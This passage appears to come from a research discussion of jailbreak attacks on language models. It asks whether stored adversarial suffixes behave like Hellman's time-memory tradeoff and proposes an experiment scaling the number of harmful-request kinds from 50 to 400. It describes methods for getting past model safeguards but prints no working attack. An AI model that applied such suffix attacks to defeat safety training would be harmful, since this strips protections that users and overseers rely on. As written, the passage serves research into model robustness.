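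Many unrelated processes produce power laws, so the slope alone wouldn't show that attacks on models work like function inversion. Hellman's formula also predicts that doubling N at the same storage quadruples the online time. An experimenter could test this by building libraries of the same size for 50, 100, 200 and 400 kinds of harmful request. If the online time rose steeply with the number of kinds, storing suffixes would resemble storing keys, but if it hardly rose, the suffixes would be exploiting a weakness that the requests share.
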